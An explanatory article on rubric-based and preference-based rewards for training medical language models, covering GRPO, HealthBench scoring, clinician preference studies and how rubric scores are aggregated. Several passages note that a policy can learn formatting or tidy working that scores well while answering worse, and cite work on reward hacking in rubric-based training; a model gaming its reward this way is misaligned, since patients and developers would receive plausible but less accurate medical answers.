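# Rubric-based and domain-adapted rewards for training language models in medicine and other expert fields

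## Background: reward signals, rubrics and the HealthBench tests

Rubric-based reward training is a form of reinforcement learning that scores a language model's answers against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain and avoid. Developers use it mainly in fields where an expert can recognise a good answer but no answer key exists, as in much of medicine, law and finance. For example, a doctor reviewing a chatbot's advice on a headache may check that it asks about sudden onset, comments sensibly on painkillers and contains no invented facts. A rubric lists these expectations separately, and a second language model checks each answer against them. The resulting score replaces older reward signals, which were either human preferences between pairs of answers or an exact match with a known solution. Most experiments so far concern medicine, where developers commonly report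 their models' results on HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025.

### Reinforcement learning on text

Training repeats three steps. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. Training includes no example answers to copy, so the policy learns about quality only through the reward.

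A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers sampled from the same prompt. For example, if four answers earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their average is 0.6, and subtracting it leaves +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The usual version then divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.19 here, to give advantages of roughly 1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. The update reinforces the 0.9 answer, leaves the 0.6 answer alone and discourages the other two, the 0.4 answer most. Lowering all four rewards by 0.3 would not change the advantages. If the four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

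*KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed team at NAVER, 2026) describes training a 31-billion-parameter medical model with a variant of this method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers only, so the 0.9 answer in the example would be compared with an average of 0.5. On questions with a known answer, the team also discards groups in which every answer earned the same reward and samples new prompts instead. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from the starting model during training.

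### Where the reward comes from

Chat models first learned in this way from preference labels, which record that a person (or another model) judged one of two answers to the same prompt to be better. A reward model learns from many such labels to give a single answer a score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, describe the standard training objective, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

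P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the scores are equal, the chance that a labeller picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 88% if A scores 2 points higher.

The formula assumes that the quality of an answer fits on one scale and that the choice between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores. Preferences therefore cannot be circular: if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. When one labeller values brevity and another thoroughness, the model treats their disagreement as noise around a single score. Liu and colleagues also point out that the objective constrains only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would fit the labels equally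 well, so a score of 3 ranks an answer against others but does not show that it is safe or correct.

An automatic check can replace human labellers. It can run tests on a program or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. The KMed team use one for examination questions. A script extracts the final answer, converts it to lower case, removes everything except letters and digits, and gives a reward of 1 if the result matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. This kind of check uses few resources and is consistent, but it requires a stored answer, and the reward usually comes only at the end, with no credit for sound intermediate steps.

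This method works imperfectly even for medical questions that have an answer key. When the KMed team removed the answer options from US licensing questions, it had to screen out items that no longer made sense, such as those that ask for the least likely option or depend on a missing image. A correct diagnosis can also fail a literal match because one disease can have several names, so the team added a language model to recheck answers that had failed.

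Open-ended questions rarely suit this kind of check. A parent who writes that a child has a fever could receive several good replies with almost no wording in common, and the best might begin by asking the child's age. The quality of a reply depends on its accuracy, its completeness and its fit with the person's situation. *KlinikeBench* (2026) shows how much a checkable answer can leave out. In its 333 tasks, a model must question a virtual patient and use clinical tools. Diagnostic accuracy among the 31 models tested reached 90.7%, yet the best models completed fewer than 30% of the tasks. A model with accuracy that high would learn little more from a reward for the diagnosis alone, even though it still fails most of the tasks.

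The remaining option is a judge, a language model that reads the answer and returns a verdict, often after writing a critique. It needs no answer key, and developers can prompt it instead of training it on a set of comparisons. In the direct comparisons on reasoning tasks that Liu and colleagues surveyed, models that write a critique typically outperform models that only output a number, though they score more slowly. A judge told only to rate an answer from one to ten has to rely on the idea of quality it learned in training, so developers use rubrics to give it explicit criteria.

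### What a rubric is

The term "rubric" comes from educational measurement, where several markers use a rubric to grade the same essay consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to language models and defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs, each of which an evaluator can check independently. The paper distinguishes between holistic rubrics, which give one overall grade, analytic rubrics, which give a grade for each dimension of quality, and atomic rubrics, which give a series of yes-or-no verdicts.

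HealthBench uses atomic rubrics, in which each criterion states one requirement or one prohibition. A criterion's weight is the number of points an answer gains or loses by meeting it. Prohibitions are written as descriptions of faults and have negative weights, so an answer that "meets" one loses points.

Some rubrics apply to every prompt, while instance-specific rubrics apply to only one. Chen and colleagues count Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, among the early efforts to make tacit standards explicit. Its "constitution" is a list of general principles, such as preferring the less harmful of two answers, that applies to every prompt. The *HealthBench* documentation page in Inspect Evals, an open-source library of model tests, illustrates instance-specific rubrics with the case of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her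 on insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 |
| Responds to the fear of needles | +6 |
| Advises consulting a clinician about the dose | +4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Explains in overly technical terms | −2 |

A general principle of helpfulness covers this conversation too, but it would leave the judge to work out for itself that the needles matter.

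### HealthBench

Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built HealthBench from 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. The model under test writes the next reply, and each conversation has its own rubric. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 unique criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a comparable Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Most of the conversations are synthetic, so the expert labour lies more in the criteria than in the dialogues. A language model generated the synthetic conversations from situations that physicians had listed, and the rest came from common health searches and from red teaming, in which physicians deliberately tried to provoke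 bad answers.

Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, context awareness for 16%, communication for 8% and instruction-following for 4%. The largest groups of conversations are about global health and answering under uncertainty, with a little over a fifth each. Just under a tenth of conversations are about emergency referrals.

The original judge, GPT-4.1, checks the reply against one criterion at a time. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring rule. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of all the positive points. In the insulin example, the positive points add up to 22. A reply that meets all four requirements and has neither fault scores 22/22, or 1. If it leaves out only the needles, it scores 16/22,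 or 0.73. If it meets all four requirements but includes an invented clinical detail, it scores 14/22, or 0.64.

The rule is compensatory, so good marks on some criteria can offset a serious fault on another. *ClinConsensus*, by contrast, gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. A single HealthBench reply can score below zero. The benchmark averages the scores over all conversations before clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1, so the average behind a published score of zero may have been negative.

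Two subsets of HealthBench appear often in the literature. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations and replaces the individual rubrics with 34 predefined criteria, which several physicians validated, for critical behaviour such as sending emergency patients to hospital. Each criterion applies to many conversations of one type, so the criteria are more specific than a list of general principles but less specific than a rubric written for a single conversation. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that its developers selected for difficulty. The best model at release, OpenAI's o3, scored 32% on it.

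All of these scores depend on the judge applying the criteria as physicians would. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes the comparison set as 29,511 judgements of whether a reply meets a criterion, each labelled by two to five physicians. The agreement measure, macro F1, averages performance on the "met" and "not met" cases so that a judge cannot do well by always answering "met". This is decent evidence, but only for the consensus criteria, which the developers had chosen for strong agreement among physicians. The comparison did not test the conversation-specific criteria, which make up nearly all of the 48,562 criteria.

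Changing the judge can also change the scores substantially. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the Consensus score was 6.4 points lower than the one OpenAI had published with GPT-4.1 as judge. But Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria. Inspect Evals ran 250 of the Hard conversations with GPT-4o-mini as judge and reported a score of 0.205 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 0.02 in the HealthBench paper. HealthBench scores from different publications are comparable only if the judge was the same.

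Scores on the full test rose quickly. In a chart that OpenAI published around the release of GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 32.0%, o3 59.8% and GPT-5 in its thinking mode 67.2%. In the original study, physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored only 13%, while physicians with access to the models of April 2025 scored 48%, about the same as those models on their own. The 13% is a poor measure of clinical skill because completeness is the largest category, so a doctor who writes three sensible sentences misses many of the points.

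By late 2026, scores on the full HealthBench test no longer distinguished strong models. Nie, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InclusionMed*, ran eight current models of varied size on it and left it out of their index of medical benchmarks because the standard deviation of the scores was no more than 4 points. Training can still produce large gains on the Hard subset. The KMed team's starting model scored 22.95 and their finished model scored 41.87, both without a reasoning trace.

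### HealthBench Professional

Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in 2026. Its 525 tasks are conversations that physicians wrote while trying out a chat assistant for clinicians, and about a third are attempts to make the assistant fail. Physicians again wrote a rubric for each task, and GPT-5.4 grades responses against it.

The main innovation is a correction for length, since longer replies tend to meet more criteria. If s is the raw score between 0 and 1 and ℓ the length of the reply in characters, the adjusted score is

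s − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2,000)

A reply of 2,000 characters has no length penalty, while one of 5,000 characters loses 0.088, or almost nine points on a scale of 100. This penalty is small compared with the value of a criterion. In the insulin rubric, meeting a five-point criterion adds 0.23 to the score, which would offset the penalty for about 7,700 extra characters.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 outperformed physicians on these tasks even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access. The KMed team used GPT-5-mini as judge, with no length adjustment, and measured scores of 69.2 for Claude Opus 5 and 66.5 for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning on, and 59.2 for their own much smaller model.

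Nie and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026 with the original judge and the length adjustment, and broke the results down by the main skill each task requires. The medians below cover the ten highest-ranked models in their index.

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
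| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |
| Median of ten models | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 47.0 |

All ten models scored higher on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions, and higher on assessing and diagnosing than on planning treatment. When the criteria were grouped by what they assess, gathering and clarifying information had the lowest median pass rate, at 66.1%.

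## What preference labels miss in medicine, and what a rubric records instead

The argument for replacing preference labels with rubrics in medicine has four premises. A preference label reduces many qualities of an answer to one bit. Surface features such as length and formatting influence that bit. In medicine, a few qualities, mainly accuracy and safety, should outweigh the others. Written criteria can name those qualities and weight them accordingly. If these premises hold, a policy trained on preferences may learn to write answers that clinicians like but should not trust, and a good rubric would help prevent this.

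### How much a vote reveals about safety

Suppose a clinician compares two replies to the woman who is afraid of needles. Reply A responds to her fear but gives no instructions for safety monitoring. Reply B gives those instructions but doesn't respond to her fear. The clinician picks A, and the label records only that choice. The label would be the same whether the clinician overlooked the missing instructions, noticed they were missing but thought the fear more urgent, or found A easier to read. A rubric would record that A met the criterion for responding to her fear and that B met the one for safety monitoring.

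If accuracy and length vary independently across thousands of pairs, a reward model can learn from the preference labels how much each contributed to the choices. If the accurate answers are nearly always the longer ones, it cannot separate the two, because either could explain the labels. A rubric also produces a single number, but its author chose the weights in advance, and anyone can inspect the verdict on each criterion.

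*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of record directly. Its data come from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians judge AI answers to clinical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several dimensions, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 means the answer could mislead or omits key constraints, and −2 means it is dangerous or materially misleading.

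These dimensions are the same for every prompt, unlike the conversation-specific criteria in HealthBench. The study therefore tests whether separate judgements contain information that a vote lacks, but not whether a detailed checklist would capture it.

For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers had both a clinician's vote and the same clinician's ratings of the two answers. They calculated two rates for each dimension. The contradiction rate is the share of votes in which the chosen answer was rated lower than the rejected one. The non-informativeness rate is the share in which the chosen answer was rated lower or the same.

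| Dimension | Chosen answer rated higher | Tie | Contradiction rate | Non-informativeness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 41.5% |
| Managing uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 45.3% |

When clinicians rated two answers differently for harmlessness, they chose the safer one 93% of the time, and when they rated them differently for accuracy, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. Their choices matched their ratings much more often than the paper's title suggests.

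The ties are a bigger problem for training. If both answers are equally safe, the clinician should choose on other grounds, but the label does not show that this happened. A reward model therefore treats a vote between two safe answers, decided by clarity, the same as a vote in which a clinician rejected a dangerous answer. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety dimensions.

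The low contradiction rates may also be too low, because the same person supplied both the vote and the ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers deserved low marks for relevance, but the crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch did not affect whether the facts were true. If an overall impression influences clinicians' ratings in the same way, their votes will match their safety ratings more often than they match the actual safety of the answers.

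### Surface features and who is judging

The evidence that surface features influence preferences is strongest for general annotators, who supply most of the labels for ordinary chat models. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that three general preference datasets all favoured the more verbose answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 chatbot answers rated by 1,396 crowdworkers, who had first said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy. Length, formatting and refusal language predicted the ratings at least as well as text measures designed to match the stated qualities. But those measures were crude, and people who valued a quality did tend to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it.

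Confident wording is more worrying than length because it can hide mistakes. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. In a separate part of the study, refusing to answer lowered a response's overall score far more than a factual error did. The models date from 2023 and the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current medical models.

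Lay readers have similar difficulty with medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, including for validity and trustworthiness. A much smaller comparison in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), with ten laypeople and five physicians, had mixed results. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate.

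Clinicians can spot errors that lay readers miss, so their preferences should be studied separately. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians who put their own questions to pairs of models. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. The researchers then added length, headings, lists, bold text and citations to the Bradley-Terry model to separate the effects of style from those of a model's underlying quality. Length no longer had a significant effect, but bold text did. Between two otherwise equal answers, one standard deviation more bold text would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. Lists slightly reduced the chance.

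Correcting for style barely changed the models' ranking, and the ratings with and without the correction had a correlation of 0.96. This is good evidence that clinicians do not vote simply on formatting, but it is less reassuring for training than for evaluation. The ranking averages over many questions and compares models whose styles are fixed. During training, a policy can change its style, and it can learn to add bold text more easily than it can learn to give better medical answers.

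Elhassan and colleagues tested the same issue with regressions that predicted each clinician's choice from differences between the two answers. One regression used the safety ratings, another used surface features, and a third used behaviour, meaning whether an answer refused or advised the user to seek further care. The measure of fit is McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted regression / log-likelihood of guessing)

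It is 0 if the features predict no better than a coin toss and approaches 1 as the predictions become certain and correct. The last column below converts it into the geometric mean probability that the regression gave to the clinician's actual choice.

| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Surface: length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
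| Behaviour: refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All features together | 0.731 | 83% |

The surface features predict votes slightly better than the safety ratings do, but the two groups overlap heavily. Their separate fits add up to 1.14, whereas the fit with both groups together is only about 0.73. If the groups were independent, those two numbers would be equal. Each group still contributes something of its own, since adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.14.

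The label "surface" is also doubtful, because completeness and clarity matter clinically. An answer that omits a warning sign, for example, can lead to injury. A regression with length alone would have tested superficial influence more fairly. The result for behaviour is weak evidence that clinicians are indifferent to caution, because refusals and escalations were rare, and neither appeared in more than 8% of answers in any group the researchers examined.

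Even a small bias in preference labels can grow during training. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), four reward models trained on a popular preference dataset favoured jargon and vague claims more strongly than people did. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes a medical example in models that interpret images. Because expert labels are expensive, developers often treat a stored reference answer as the preferred one in each pair. These references tend to be shorter and more structured than the model's own answers. The trained model learned to copy their length and got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy did not improve. The problem came from how the pairs were built, not from clinicians choosing short answers, and it shrank when both answers came from the model itself.

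### Whether the preferred models are the safer ones

Preference did not closely track safety in the results of Elhassan and colleagues. They count any rating of −1 or −2 as a failure. Of the 12 models in their results table, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest preference score and also the highest failure rate for harmlessness, at 18.0%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the second-lowest preference score but failed in only 6.8% of ratings.

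In other pairs of models, though, the preferred one failed less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat, second and third on preference, had failure rates of 7.2% and 5.0%, while GPT-4o came last on preference and failed in 15.7% of ratings. One of the paper's figures gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the correlation across the 12 rows of the results table is about −0.06, which is effectively zero.

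The models were also not tested on the same tasks. Specialties chose which models to test, and models that accept images got more of the difficult image-based cases, such as electrocardiograms, where 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor Llama 3.3 70B had image tasks, so images cannot explain the gap between them, but a different mix of specialties or longer cases could. Harmlessness failures rose from 22% on shorter cases to 37% on longer ones. Both rates are higher than any model's rate in the results table, which is hard to reconcile. The comparisons within pairs are therefore much better evidence than the ranking, since both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt.

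Counting votes cannot settle whether accuracy and safety should matter most. The argument for putting them first is that a clear explanation does not make up for a wrong dose. But the importance of other qualities depends on the task. Clinicians gave written reasons for 153 of the MedArena votes, and Wu and colleagues found that about a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, while only about a fifth concerned accuracy. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% concerned presentation and clarity, which is reasonable because patients cannot follow instructions they do not understand.

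A rubric can set these weights for each prompt, whereas a reward model has to learn from the labels when clarity should matter more. But listing a fault in a rubric does not guarantee that it will dominate the score. Under HealthBench's scoring rule, the insulin reply that invented a clinical detail still scored 0.64.

### Checklists against trained reward models

The evidence so far concerns what labels contain. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) tested replacing reward models with checklists during training. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, several times on instructions from real chatbot conversations. In each run, the model wrote two answers to each instruction, and a scoring method picked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without GRPO's group averages,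 then made the winning answer more probable relative to the losing one.

For the checklist version, a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, used sample answers of varying quality to list the ways an answer to that instruction could fail. It then scored both answers from 0 to 100 on each item, using short programs to help with items such as "contains this keyword". The answer with the higher weighted average won. Two other versions used trained reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to pick the winner. Another used the same large model as the judge, with almost the same prompt but no checklist.

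| Source of the training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

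In the last two rows, the same judge made the model worse on all five tests without a checklist and better on all five with one. The gain therefore came from the checklist items and not merely from using a larger model as judge.

The comparison with reward models is closer than the paper's title implies. The checklist version came first on IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, which check whether an answer satisfies explicit constraints, and this is also what a checklist rewards. Skywork did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which compare whole answers with those of another model. Its lead was narrow on Arena-Hard and wide on AlpacaEval. Longer answers don't fully explain the AlpacaEval lead, because Skywork still scored 41.5 against 37.1 for the checklist version after a correction for length.

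Safety was the checklists' weakest area. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring method can pick the better of two answers, the checklist method scored 71.4 in the safety category, compared with 93.0 for Skywork and 90.5 for ArmoRM. A likely reason is that the checklist items came from the user's instruction, so a checklist for a harmful request will reward an answer that complies. Viswanathan and colleagues state that their method is not meant to replace safety training.

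None of the five tests is medical, and no physician wrote or checked the items. The experiment supports the general claim that written criteria can be a better training signal than an unaided judgement, but a medical rubric would need explicit safety requirements to gain the expected advantage.

### The case for keeping comparisons

Criteria also depend on someone's judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer met one of the consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had only two graders. Since 77% of verdicts were "met", two physicians giving verdicts at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians agreed more often than chance, but not by a large margin, even though the criteria had been chosen for strong agreement.

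Much of the wording requires a value judgement rather than a factual check. A panel of three language models classed about 70% of the criteria as normative, though they agreed only moderately. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and which criterion was being judged explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but only 13.4% of the time when the only uncertainty was medical, about the same as when there was no uncertainty. Clearer, more complete conversations might therefore reduce disagreement more than better-worded criteria would, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

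Clinicians in MOOVE had similar trouble when rating qualities separately. They agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness, which complicates the case for rubrics because accuracy is one of the qualities a rubric is supposed to isolate. Preference votes may be no more consistent, but experts can still disagree about a quality when asked about it by name.

Comparisons also let a clinician reject an answer for a fault that nobody thought to put in a rubric. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) gives an example about exercise in pregnancy. A clinician and a language model both judged a reply incomplete, but for unrelated reasons. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model wanted advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia that make exercise unsafe. A rubric written by either one could give full marks to a reply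 that the other would fault. A preference vote can reflect both omissions, but it doesn't identify them. Comparisons are also a check on rubric training, because judges working without a rubric sometimes prefer the model without that training.

Medical schools have had a version of this debate for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students rotate through stations with simulated patients while examiners score them. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) argued in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* that checklists were poor at recognising experience. But later research found that, at most stations, checklists tracked residents' level of training about as well as overall ratings did. Even so, Canadian specialty examinations with an oral or practical part have moved to overall rating scales. *Competence by Design* explains that these scales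 reward thoughtful answers, whereas completeness may be a more suitable standard for junior learners. The same concern applies to HealthBench's emphasis on completeness.

Preference training can also improve safety. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, reports that a model aligned with clinicians' preferences collected through MOOVE improved on 11 dimensions, including safety, fairness and clarity. The model was compared with its base version, so the result shows that clinicians' votes contain useful information about safety, but not whether training on separate criteria would have produced a larger gain.

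Developers can combine preference labels with rubrics, and some derive rubrics from preference pairs. Elhassan and colleagues propose a simpler combination for ranking models. If a clinician preferred answer A but rated B higher for harmlessness or accuracy, they reverse the label and then refit the Bradley-Terry model. This moved several of the more conservative models up the ranking. However, at the contradiction rates above, it would reverse at most about 6% of votes, and it leaves the much larger number of ties unchanged.

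## How a rubric becomes a reward

Viswanathan and colleagues used checklists only to pick the better of two answers, and their model then learned from the pair. A rubric score can also serve directly as the reward in GRPO. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI tried this in medicine and science, and later work, including *KMed-31B Technical Report*, builds on their method.

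### From a prompt to an update

Before training begins, a language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) reads each question with a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, Important ones cover key reasoning and completeness, and Optional ones cover style or extra depth. Pitfalls are common mistakes or omissions. Rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so most are close to the minimum length.

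Each criterion has to make sense without outside knowledge. For a question about stones in the ureter, the criterion requires the answer to identify non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan, not just to name the best scan, so a judge that knows little about kidney stones can still check it. The rubric therefore supplies much of the expertise the judge would otherwise need, but it may also repeat any mistake in the reference answer.

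During training, the policy receives the question but not the rubric. It samples 16 answers with enough randomness that they differ, and GPT-4o-mini scores each one against the rubric. GRPO then uses the group's average and standard deviation to convert the 16 rewards into advantages, and updates the policy. Gunjal and colleagues ran 300 updates on one machine with eight GPUs.

### Two ways to combine the criteria

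In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. A typical prompt has 16 answers and 7.5 criteria, so it requires about 120 verdicts.

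Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, which makes scores comparable between long and short rubrics. But this division makes almost no difference to training with standard GRPO. All 16 answers share one rubric, so their rewards, average and standard deviation are all divided by the same total, which cancels out. The policy learns only from criteria that some of the 16 answers meet and others miss.

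Pitfalls need separate treatment because they describe faults. Gunjal and colleagues count them in positive form, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the fault. HealthBench instead subtracts points when an answer has the fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the positive version for rubrics that contain negative weights:

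r = (Σ over requirements of w_j c_j + Σ over faults of |w_j| (1 − c_j)) / Σ |w_j|

In the insulin rubric from HealthBench, the requirements are worth 22 points and the faults 10. A reply that meets every requirement but invents a clinical detail scores 14/22, or 0.64, under HealthBench's rule and 24/32, or 0.75, under this one. An empty reply scores 0 under HealthBench's rule and 0.31 under this one, because it avoids every fault. Both rules rank the answers to any one prompt in the same order, and standard GRPO computes the same advantages from either set of scores.

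The choice matters if developers also clip negative scores to zero, as the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does. Two poor answers with raw scores of −0.1 and −0.4 would then receive the same reward, so training would not favor the less harmful one.

Implicit aggregation leaves the weighing to the judge:

r = f(x, y, {d_1, …, d_k})

The judge f receives the prompt x, the answer y and all k criteria with their labels. It returns one whole number from 1 to 10, which the developers rescale to between 0 and 1. Its instructions are to consider the criteria "holistically" and to give a lower score to an answer that violates several of them, but they don't specify how much an Essential criterion counts.

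Having the judge give each answer one overall score takes 16 calls per prompt instead of about 120, and nobody has to choose numerical weights. But developers lose the verdicts on individual criteria, so they can't see why one answer scored 6 and another 7. Also, with only ten possible scores for 16 answers, some answers must tie even if their quality differs.

### A worked example: how much bicarbonate to give

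One rubric in the medical training set concerns the dose of bicarbonate for a patient whose blood is too acidic. Doctors can estimate the dose from the patient's weight and base deficit, a measure of how much acid-neutralising base the blood lacks. They often replace only part of the deficit at first, because too much bicarbonate can make the blood too alkaline.

The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. Answers A and B in the table are invented examples. Answer A shows its calculation but gets the wrong dose. Answer B gives the right dose and explains why partial correction is sensible, but shows no calculation.

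| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose (Essential) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Calculation, steps, patient data and base-deficit reading (one Essential, two Important, one Optional) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Case for partial correction (Important) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Warning about overcorrection (Pitfall) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | 0.68 | 0.49 |

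If the average reward in the group were 0.58, GRPO would train the policy to write more answers like A, which has the wrong dose, and fewer like B.

A wins because four criteria assess the working, and an answer that shows a calculation is likely to meet several of them at once. The rubric-writing instructions define an Essential criterion as one without which the response is invalid, but the formula only deducts the criterion's weight if the response fails it, which is 19% of the total here. B would win only if the correct dose had a weight above 2.0, more than twice that of any other criterion.

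This rubric is fairly typical. Across the medical set, about 31% of criteria are Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfalls. With the weights used in training, Essential criteria account for about 42% of the available points, so an answer to a typical question could miss all of them and still score 0.58 on the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this kind of compensation as the main weakness of the weighted sum, still the most common way to combine verdicts.

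Under implicit aggregation, the judge could give A a low score because the dose is labelled Essential, or it could give A an 8 because the working is tidy. The score depends on the judge's medical judgment, which detailed criteria were supposed to make less important.

The wording of the pitfall is another weak point. The instructions for writing medical rubrics require pitfalls to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so a pitfall about a missing warning describes the omission. The table follows the paper's scoring note, under which an answer earns the 0.9 points by giving the warning. A judge that took "Does not mention" literally would instead give those points to an answer that left out the warning, and the scores of A and B would fall to 0.51 and 0.32.

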